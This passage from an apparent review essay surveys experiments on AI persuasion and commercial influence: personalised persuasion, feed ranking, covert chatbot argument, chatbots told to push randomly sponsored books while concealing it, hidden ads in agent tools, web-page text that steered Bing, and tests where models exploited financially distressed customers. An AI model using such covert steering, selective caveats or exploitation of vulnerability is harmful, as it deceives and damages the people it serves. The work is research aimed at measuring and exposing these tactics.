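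That is the strongest result in favour of personalisation, but it is imprecise, since the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 26% to 161%. A far larger set of experiments found a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising:

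- putting the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions;
- training the model on past conversations together with data about the people in them;
- training a second model to pick whichever reply would work best on that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points of opinion change on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Training open models to choose generally persuasive replies added 2.32 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

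The larger experiments deserve more weight, so tailoring probably increases influence, but only slightly. However, those experiments tested political arguments and gave the models only a few survey answers about each person, whereas a company may hold years of someone's searches, purchases and private conversations. Nobody has tested whether a model could use such records to exploit a gambling habit, for example, and it is hard to see how researchers could do so ethically.

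### Changing what people see in their feeds

A feed tailors what each user sees by selecting items, without writing any. Facebook ran the first famous experiment on this, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, the company left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.02 standard deviations. The public reaction was mostly about ethics, and *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* notes that critics have faulted online experiments in general for being run with so little consent.

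Newer experiments measure attitudes and find larger effects. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Moving these posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by about as much.

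In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*Nature*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

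The ranking of a feed can change people within days or weeks, and the change may outlast the ranking. The experiments are less informative about the role of personal data. Piccardi and colleagues applied the same ranking rule to everyone in a group and still had an effect. X's algorithm does use data about each person, but it also differs from a chronological feed in many other ways.

### Whether tailoring pays

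Defenders of advertising usually argue that it barely works. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, a study based on large experiments at Facebook, that advertising's effects on outcomes tend to be small. The effect was also small in the beauty campaign, where a matched advertisement brought in about five more purchases per 100,000 people than a mismatched one.

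But showing an advertisement costs so little that even tiny effects can be profitable. In the beauty campaign, each sale cost about a third less when the advertisement matched the audience, and the profit was around 410% of the money spent, compared with 219% to 300% for the mismatched versions. Language models also write extra versions for almost nothing, so even a very small gain may be worthwhile. Small effects are evidence against the idea that advertisers can control minds, but they don't suggest that companies would avoid the technique.

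A platform can also make money from prediction without influencing anyone. If its software shows an advertisement for a crossword app to people who were about to install it anyway, many will install it, and the advertiser may credit the advertisement. According to Burtch and colleagues, Meta's A/B tests measure sales that followed an advertisement, with no comparison group of people who saw none. An advertiser who relies on these tests can't tell how many of those sales would have happened anyway. The industry's huge revenues are therefore poor evidence that its methods influence people.

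### What people notice, and whether it protects them

Knowing that a message is tailored seems to offer little protection. In their 2024 experiments, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and this did not significantly change how well the matching worked. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested pop-up warnings that appeared when a political message fitted the reader's personality closely enough to suggest targeting, and matched messages remained more persuasive despite the warnings.

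People are also bad at noticing when a persuader gets the facts wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied.

Hidden persuasion over a longer period is easier to sense. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they changed the instructions for a randomly chosen group so that, for the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only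 where the subject fitted naturally.

These users were slightly more likely than the others to say that the service was biased (by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points). They were also slightly less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, which supports the argument that companies that abuse users lose business to competitors.

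The support is limited because the users, though they said they were less keen to stay, sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks and trusted the service just as much. Competition can only discourage tactics that customers notice and dislike, and some manipulative tactics easily escape notice or dislike, as the companion apps' "one more thing" reply did.

### Adding up small effects

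The eight weeks of covert argument changed users' views very little. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, support moved by 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. A broader index of three questions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. At the end of the study, Velez and colleagues also gave some users of the ordinary chatbot a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, which moved support for the payment by 21 points.

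Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten of these users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments, but their views shifted no more than other users' did.

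AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans when people are willing to listen. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 6,923 people, AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When raising money for Save the Children, the AI increased donations by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while canvassers whose firm had worked for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence.

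The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers reached again, mostly about ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

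Some arithmetic shows what a 1-point shift could mean. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users quietly argues for a ballot measure, and support among them rises by 1 point:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 more supporters

If all ten million vote, 100,000 more supporters would turn a loss of 4.95 million to 5.05 million into a win by the same margin, but a measure that would have lost by 4.5 million to 5.5 million would still lose. The experiment's uncertainty ranges from 160,000 fewer supporters to 370,000 more. If the effect faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 14,000 of the 100,000 would remain ten months later.

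The company could win the same 100,000 supporters if about 476,000 users, fewer than one in twenty, each had one openly persuasive conversation and those conversations raised support by 21 points. The number of people reached therefore matters as much as the technique, but most people don't go to a chatbot to argue about basic income. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

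Commercial influence doesn't face the same obstacle, because a person who asks a chatbot for a hotel has already raised the subject the company wants to influence them on, and expects a recommendation. The political result may therefore understate how much a chatbot could influence purchases. Averages can also hide harm to a small share of people, as they did with the chatbot that exploited 2% of its users. If a feed with ten million users drew one in a thousand into ruinous gambling, it would harm 10,000 people.

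### Targeting that helps, and what is left of the argument

Defenders of targeting say that it mostly helps people by showing them things they want. Matz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that advertisers could direct people with early signs of depression to professional advice, but also warned that a casino could use the same method to find people whose personalities put them at risk of problem gambling. The data work equally well for both purposes, and how a company uses them depends on who pays and what the system is rewarded for. Targeting therefore need not be manipulative, but that is no reason to trust a company that profits when its users choose badly.

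The evidence supports modest versions of the claims that personal data expose people's weaknesses and that tailoring messages can be profitable. People often fail to notice influence, and noticing it does not reliably protect them. Small effects can add up if they last, reach enough people and push in the same direction. The evidence is weakest for the claim on which the argument most depends, that personal data make persuasion much more powerful. In the best experiments so far, personal data add less than half a point, while a model with no personal data about its listener can shift opinion by around ten points in one conversation. On this evidence, a law that took away a company's personal data but left it in control of the chatbot or the feed would leave most of its persuasive power in place.

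## Hidden sales influence in AI conversations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer shoppers towards sponsored products when they ask it for advice, and how often they notice.

### The book experiment

The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. They browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and each chose one book to receive after the study. Without telling them, the software picked a fifth of the books they saw at random and treated those as sponsored. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

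- **Search with placement.** An ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without saying so.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot offered five books at a time and put the sponsored one first, but described all five neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot had the same instruction, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
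- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

The software randomly assigned each chat user to one of five models. Two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three were American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

After choosing a book, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1 in cash. The researchers then explained the purpose of the study, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again.

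| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
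| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did little by itself to change how often people chose sponsored books. That rate rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. It fell by about a third when the chatbot concealed its persuasion, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as chance would predict, and few of them noticed the persuasion.

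Most people who missed the steering didn't suspect any bias. In the persuasion version, a minority reported a bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the search version, where only the order of the results was biased, the figure was 24%, close to what guessing would produce.

The share of users who chose a sponsored book in the persuasion version ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had only about 80 users in that version, so the differences could be due to chance.

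### How large the influence was

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence with the formula that the hotel example used earlier:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Applied to the book experiment, the symbols mean the following:

- P(… | …) is the probability of whatever stands before the bar, given whatever stands after it.
- x is the event that the participant chooses a sponsored book.
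- do(π) is the case in which the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books, and do(∅) the case in which nobody promoted them.
- u stands for the participant's tastes.
- c is the situation, which includes the request, the books on offer and the type of shop.

Nobody can choose their first book both with and without the chatbot being instructed to promote sponsored books, so the experiment estimates the average difference between groups. With the instruction, the probability of choosing a sponsored book was 61.2%. The ideal comparison would be a chatbot with no sponsorship, but the experiment had no such group. However, the software picked the sponsored books at random, so if nobody promoted them, people would choose them about 20% of the time, whatever they liked to read.

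| Baseline | Influence of open persuasion | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 61.2 − 20.0 = 41.2 points | Everything the shop did to promote sponsored books |
| Search with placement | 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8 points | Replacing a search page that favours sponsors with a chatbot that argues for them |
| Chat with placement | 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 points | Adding persuasion to a chatbot that already puts sponsored books first |

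Salvi and colleagues emphasise the comparison with search, which is useful to a retailer deciding whether to replace its search page. It fits the formula less well because it changes both the intervention and the type of shop, which is part of c. The 41.2-point effect is closest to what Qiu and Mei define. Against the same baseline, concealed persuasion had an effect of 20.7 points.

All of these figures are far larger than the effects of most political persuasion, but they measure choices that are easier to change. A person choosing among five unfamiliar novels has no settled view about which is best, whereas most voters have some opinion about a policy before a chatbot mentions it.

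### Why the labels did little

Salvi and colleagues predicted that the label and warning would reduce the chatbot's influence. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment can't rule out a moderately useful label. But even with a fall of 15.2 points, the chatbot would keep most of its influence. This comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

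The way the chatbots described the books may explain this result. Three AI models coded the descriptions, and the researchers checked a sample against their own coding. In the persuasion version, the chatbots used glowing language for almost every sponsored book and rarely for the others. They were also much more likely to link the sponsored book to something the person had said they liked. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false.

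The chatbots also made the other books sound less appealing, either by adding caveats, such as a warning about slow pacing, or by describing them in a flat line that read like a genre label. These two tactics predicted whether people chose the sponsored book better than anything the chatbots said in its favour. This evidence is correlational, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, and some people may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to steer.

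A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label on one book has reason to be wary of praise for it, but can't tell from the label that the chatbot has played down the other four. A caveat about an unlabelled book looks like honest advice. The chatbots behaved almost identically with and without the label, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the advice. In support of this, 60% of the labelled group reported no bias, even though they had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. Some of them may have thought that openly labelled promotion isn't bias. If so, the detection figures understate what they knew.

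*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement lowered people's trust in the AI, even though they had asked for that kind of product, because the AI seemed less neutral. If ad labels reduce trust in an assistant more than they reduce sales, its owner has a reason to make the labels hard to notice.

### What the cash offer shows about harm

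People in the persuasion versions kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real enthusiasm, since people who had only given in to pressure should have been glad to take the dollar. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion versions, compared with 1.2 for search.

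The fall looks small because most people had already taken the cash. In the persuasion version without labels, about 152 people kept their book at first, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, then gave it up. In the search version, 10 of about 133 did, or one in thirteen. Some may have done so out of annoyance at the researchers, who had told them the study was about manipulation by AI.

The cash offer is reasonable evidence that steering did not leave people with books they wanted much less, but weak evidence that steering does no harm. About two-thirds of participants preferred one dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few cared much about the choice in any version. The sales pitch could also have raised the value people put on the book. Someone who has just heard that a novel is unforgettable may keep it and then find it dull, and nobody asked participants what they thought after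 reading.

The book experiment's design also limited the possible harm. The software picked each sponsored book at random from the five that best matched the request, so it was usually about as suitable as the others. Real sellers, however, may pay most to promote goods with high profit margins. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between the interests of users and sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of that work, reports that most of the 23 models in the original study recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after only a gentle nudge from the operator. These tests measured the models' recommendations without human buyers, so they complement the book experiment, where people made the choice but had little to lose.

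*Just Ask for a Table* also found that when the user asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations became 47 times rarer on average across ten open models and disappeared in two OpenAI models. This defence requires the user to think of asking, and most of the book buyers suspected nothing. An operator could also respond by telling its chatbot to slant the table.

The effect seen with books could be weaker or stronger for a laptop or a pension. The task took about 11 minutes and cost participants nothing, and they were asked not to look the books up elsewhere. People spending their own money would check more, which should weaken the effect. But it could be stronger if they had used the same assistant for months and come to trust it, or if an advertiser promoted products to the people most likely to want them.

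By the combined standard set out earlier, the persuasion was manipulative even when the book turned out to be a good choice. The chatbots chose their words to sell whichever book the software had picked at random, and their selective caveats misled people about the alternatives.

### Advertisements woven into ordinary answers

The book buyers knew they were choosing a product. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead studied people who were using a chatbot for other things. The chatbot they built looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. It identified the topic of each conversation and guessed the user's background, interests and personality. It then picked one of ten products linked to the topic and worked it into the answer.

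The 179 participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing stories and drafting cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. In one teacher's cover letter, the chatbot included a sentence about using Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials.

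Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, partly because some mistook the product links for references. Ratings were lower when the "Sponsored" link was present. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are suggestive at best.

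GPT-4o, used as a judge on a standard test of conversation, disagreed with the participants and scored the version with advertisements lower in every category. A company that relied on user ratings might therefore not notice that advertising had made its chatbot worse.

When the researchers brought up advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive. Several had already become suspicious during the conversation, and far more of them questioned the chatbot than clicked on the link. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no. People seem to expect an assistant to explain its own advertising, but the explanation helps them only if the assistant's owner has made it answer truthfully.

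Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases. Their system inserted an advertisement whenever the product was even remotely relevant, so each participant saw about eight. A real service could show fewer, which would annoy people less and make the advertisements harder to spot.

### Four levels of commercial influence

A product name is the easiest kind of commercial influence to find, because an auditor can search for it. Qiu and Mei describe four levels, each harder to observe than the one before:

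1. **Product mention.** The assistant names a particular product, such as Canva in the cover letter.
2. **Framing.** The assistant makes a category or point of view more prominent. Someone who wants to get fit hears that they should invest in a good treadmill, because the leading treadmill maker has paid for that advice.
3. **Redirection of actions.** The assistant steers what the person does next, for instance by suggesting a follow-up question that leads to a sponsor's service.
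4. **Preference shaping.** Over many conversations, the assistant changes what the person wants, for example by repeatedly treating one brand as the mark of good quality.

Framing can sell a product without naming it. Qiu and Mei show this by splitting the probability of a purchase into two steps:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c), summed over every X

Here x is the purchase of a particular product, and X is the category or point of view that the answer brings forward. Suppose people tell a chatbot that they are always tired, and it suggests vitamin supplements to 20% of them and better sleep to the rest. Suppose also that 40% of those who hear about supplements buy the leading brand, and none of the others do. The brand then sells to 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of these users. If the supplement industry pays to have the chatbot suggest supplements to 50% of them, sales rise to 20%. The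 brand gains 12 points without appearing in any answer, so there is no sentence to label as an advertisement. (The numbers are invented; the scenario is adapted from Qiu and Mei.)

The same formula applies to the deeper levels if X stands for the situation the person ends up in next, or the preferences they develop. An auditor then has to estimate what the person would otherwise have done or wanted, which takes much more data than finding a brand name.

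One conversation can combine several levels. Qiu and Mei cite the book experiment as evidence about product mention, but its chatbots gained most where they cast doubt on rival books, which is framing. Qiu and Mei also cite a separate experiment on framing by Amir Tohidi and colleagues, in which articles written by a language model shifted readers' views on policy through selective emphasis while keeping the facts accurate.

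There is much less evidence for commercial preference shaping. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendly chatbot made people more interested in having an AI companion, but that was interest in the technology, not in a sponsor's products. The eight weeks of covert argument about basic income barely changed anyone's view. Preference shaping would be the hardest level of influence to detect, but that isn't evidence that it is common.

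### How payment could reach a travel agent

An AI agent that books travel makes many choices its user never sees. Suppose a woman asks one to find a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. Qiu and Mei identify several points where a payment could change the result.

The agent first assembles its context, the text that the language model reads before it acts. This includes the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier conversations. A hotel chain could pay for a line in the instructions that calls its hotels a dependable choice for short stays. The woman sees only her own request and the agent's reply.

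Next the agent chooses a tool, such as Expedia or Booking.com. A search page still lists a demoted competitor, but if the agent consults only one booking site, it won't find a hotel that sells only through the other.

Some invented numbers show how much this choice matters. Suppose a hotel sells through only one of two sites. If the agent consults that site, the hotel has a 60% chance of making its shortlist, and the agent recommends it from the shortlist 30% of the time. With the agent equally likely to consult either site, the hotel's chance of a recommendation is:

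0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%

If the site pays to have the agent consult it 90% of the time, the chance rises to 16.2%. The chance for a similar hotel that sells only through the other site falls from 9% to 1.8%. Even if the agent judges every hotel on its shortlist fairly, the payment still determines much of the outcome. Qiu and Mei call this a cascade, because each step can work only with the options that earlier steps passed on.

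On the chosen site, the agent also sets filters and chooses how to sort the results. Sorting by "recommended" instead of by price could let the site's commercial ranking influence the shortlist.

After the trip, the agent may save a note that the woman likes the chain where it booked her. If a payment influenced that booking, the note carries the influence into later trips without further payment, even though she may never have compared the chain with another. Agents can also act on a schedule. This one might message her in March to suggest a weekend away, when she had no plan to travel and so no alternatives in mind.

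*TourMart* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI travel agents for steering customers towards options that earn commission, but leaves tests with human participants to later work. Researchers have more evidence about how agents react to advertising. In a 2026 study by Amine Allouah and colleagues, which Qiu and Mei cite, AI shopping agents were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose products that the platform endorsed. Labels may therefore protect people better when an agent reads them than when a person does, but this gives sellers a reason to omit the label or buy an endorsement.

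Whom an agent is told to act for also affects how it treats sponsored products. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which agents penalized products labelled "Sponsored" less when their instructions said they were acting for a booking platform.

### What companies are known to do

The experiments show what language models can do when told to favour a sponsor, but they don't show that any company gives such an instruction. The companies whose large assistants carry advertisements say they keep the advertisements separate from the answers. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT that found its advertisements below the answer, as OpenAI describes.

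Advertising already reaches agents through the tools they call. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Such a server might let an agent search a shop's stock. Of the 101,363 servers that answered without a password, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements in response to test requests.

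Researchers examined 6,499 advertisements and found that only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% gave none of the information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the commercial relationship. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Many were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission if someone buys. A commission doesn't prove that the operator steered users toward a product, since the operator may have added the link to a result that would have appeared anyway.

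The servers often adapted their advertisements to the request. A question phrased as an intention to buy drew noticeably different advertisements from a general question on the same subject, but the level of disclosure from each tool stayed the same. Even a clear label reaches the user only if the agent's model repeats it. The survey examined only what the servers sent, so it didn't measure how many advertisements or labels appeared in an agent's final answer. It also missed servers that require a login, and Pouryousef and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

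| Level | Shown in experiments | Known commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | Chatbots steered book buyers; many people missed advertisements woven into answers | Labelled advertisements near answers; mostly unlabelled ones in some agents' tools |
| Framing | Chatbots played down rival books; selective emphasis shifted policy views | No known service sells it |
| Redirection of actions | Shopping agents responded to labels, list position and platform endorsements | Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly dropped |
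| Preference shaping | No direct test with products; covert political arguments had little effect over eight weeks | No clear case |

The gaps in the last column are weak evidence that assistants aren't secretly influencing sales, because outsiders can't inspect an assistant's hidden instructions or training. Sellers can also influence an assistant whose owner keeps a promise to carry no advertisements. Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues, whom Qiu and Mei cite, made Microsoft's Bing chatbot 2.5 times more likely to recommend a particular camera by manipulating the text of a web page that it read.

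## How influence is measured and manipulation detected

An outsider who suspects that a chatbot is steering its users usually has little to go on except the conversations. A transcript can show that the chatbot hurried or flattered a customer, but not whether the customer would have bought the product anyway or came to regret it. Researchers therefore need to keep four questions apart:

| Question | Usual method | Main weakness |
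|---|---|---|
| Does the model use manipulative tactics? | Scripted tests, and judge models that read transcripts | The tactics may have no effect |
| Do people change? | Ratings before and after a conversation; records of what people do | People also change for other reasons |
| Did the model cause the change? | Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions | Most are short, with little at stake |
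| Was the change bad for them? | Long-term audits that follow users of a deployed system | People disagree about what counts as bad |

A model's propensity to manipulate concerns only the tactics it uses. Measuring its efficacy requires showing that people changed and that the model caused the change. A model can score high on both propensity and efficacy without leaving anyone worse off.

Researchers also have to choose which kind of influence to test. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes how her team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divides influence into three abilities. Deception is deliberately misinforming a user, persuasion is directly convincing people to believe or do something, and relationship-seeking is encouraging people to treat the system as a social partner.

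The Institute has run separate experiments on each. For deception, 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to keep information from any partner who turned out to be an AI, and the AI systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. The other two experiments, described earlier, were the study of political persuasion with 77,000 people and the month-long study of friendly chatbots. Testing each separately is easier, but a real chatbot can combine all three, for instance by using the trust it has built to make a false claim more convincing.

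### Testing a model without people

The easiest test to run is to send a model a fixed list of prompts and score its replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to draw out six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that trick or pressure users. The six are favouring the developer's own products, cultivating friendship to keep users, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

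They gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies. Three of those models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then judged every reply. The judges found the pattern in 48% of cases on average, with rates from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the 48% is not the rate that an ordinary user would meet. The benchmark also counts some things that aren't manipulation, such as agreeing to give criminal advice. The judges were not entirely neutral, since Google's Gemini rated replies from Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other two judges did. All 14 models are now old, and Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. DarkBench is most useful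 for comparing models under identical conditions.

Those private instructions matter most when a business uses someone else's model to serve its customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the business adds one sentence telling the assistant what to sell. In one scenario, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant to help choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline's instructions told it to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

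The test has three steps, which the researchers repeated for 15 models and 540 scenarios:

1. Ask the model many times which of two options it recommends, and keep the scenario only if it clearly prefers one.
2. Instruct it to sell the other option.
3. Compare its replies to two customers whose messages differ in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and a statement that money is not an issue.

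The result they wanted was how much more the sales goal increases exploitation for a vulnerable customer than for a comfortable one:

τ = (e(goal, vulnerable) − e(no goal, vulnerable)) − (e(goal, control) − e(no goal, control))

Here e is the share of replies that use what the customer disclosed as a reason, or as pressure, to take the option being sold. Suppose the goal raises e from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 3% to 10% for customers who say they have plenty. Then τ is 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes any general increase in pushiness.

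Fourteen of the 15 models followed the sales goal, and 12 exploited distress or financial strain. Among the nine open models, τ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain, compared with about 20 points for both in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew it well.

Of two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the option it was instructed to sell, while GPT-5.4 mini did so in 31% of replies. But GPT-5.4 mini was less likely to use a customer's circumstances to sell when the customer was short of money. It advised one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions.

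This is a better test of propensity than DarkBench because it shows that the business's goal caused the change in tactics. It also gives a rough measure of harm, since the model steers each customer away from what it would otherwise have advised. But the customers were invented and each received only one reply, so the test doesn't show how many real customers would have taken the voucher.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

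Researchers need human participants to find out whether tactics work. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side without disclosing its goal. For half of these people, the researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they had given it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

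Participants then rated their view again and faced two decisions:

- **Policy.** They could sign a petition, and give part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** After dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, they could ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a real bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** After comparing two food supplements, they could ask to see a health adviser, and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

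The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
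| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(These percentages follow from the participant counts in the paper. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the opposite side.)

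The model had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed far more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. In policy, both versions changed beliefs and led to more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, neither version detectably changed what people did.

In one health result, by contrast, the model that had only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did (50% against 58%). This may be partly because the health cards, which took the form of focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. Performing worse than a strong baseline doesn't show that a model is harmless.

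The choice of statistic can also make an effect look larger. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare groups by the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't. The largest is 4.76, for strengthened views in finance. In percentages, that is a rise from 17% to 49%, or a little under three times as many people.

The researchers assigned people at random, so the differences between the groups can be attributed to what each group read or talked to. In that respect, the study estimates the same kind of quantity as Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence. But someone who can question a chatbot about an investment fund may understand the fund better as a result, so the finance results mix honest persuasion with manipulation.

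### Why more tactics need not mean more influence

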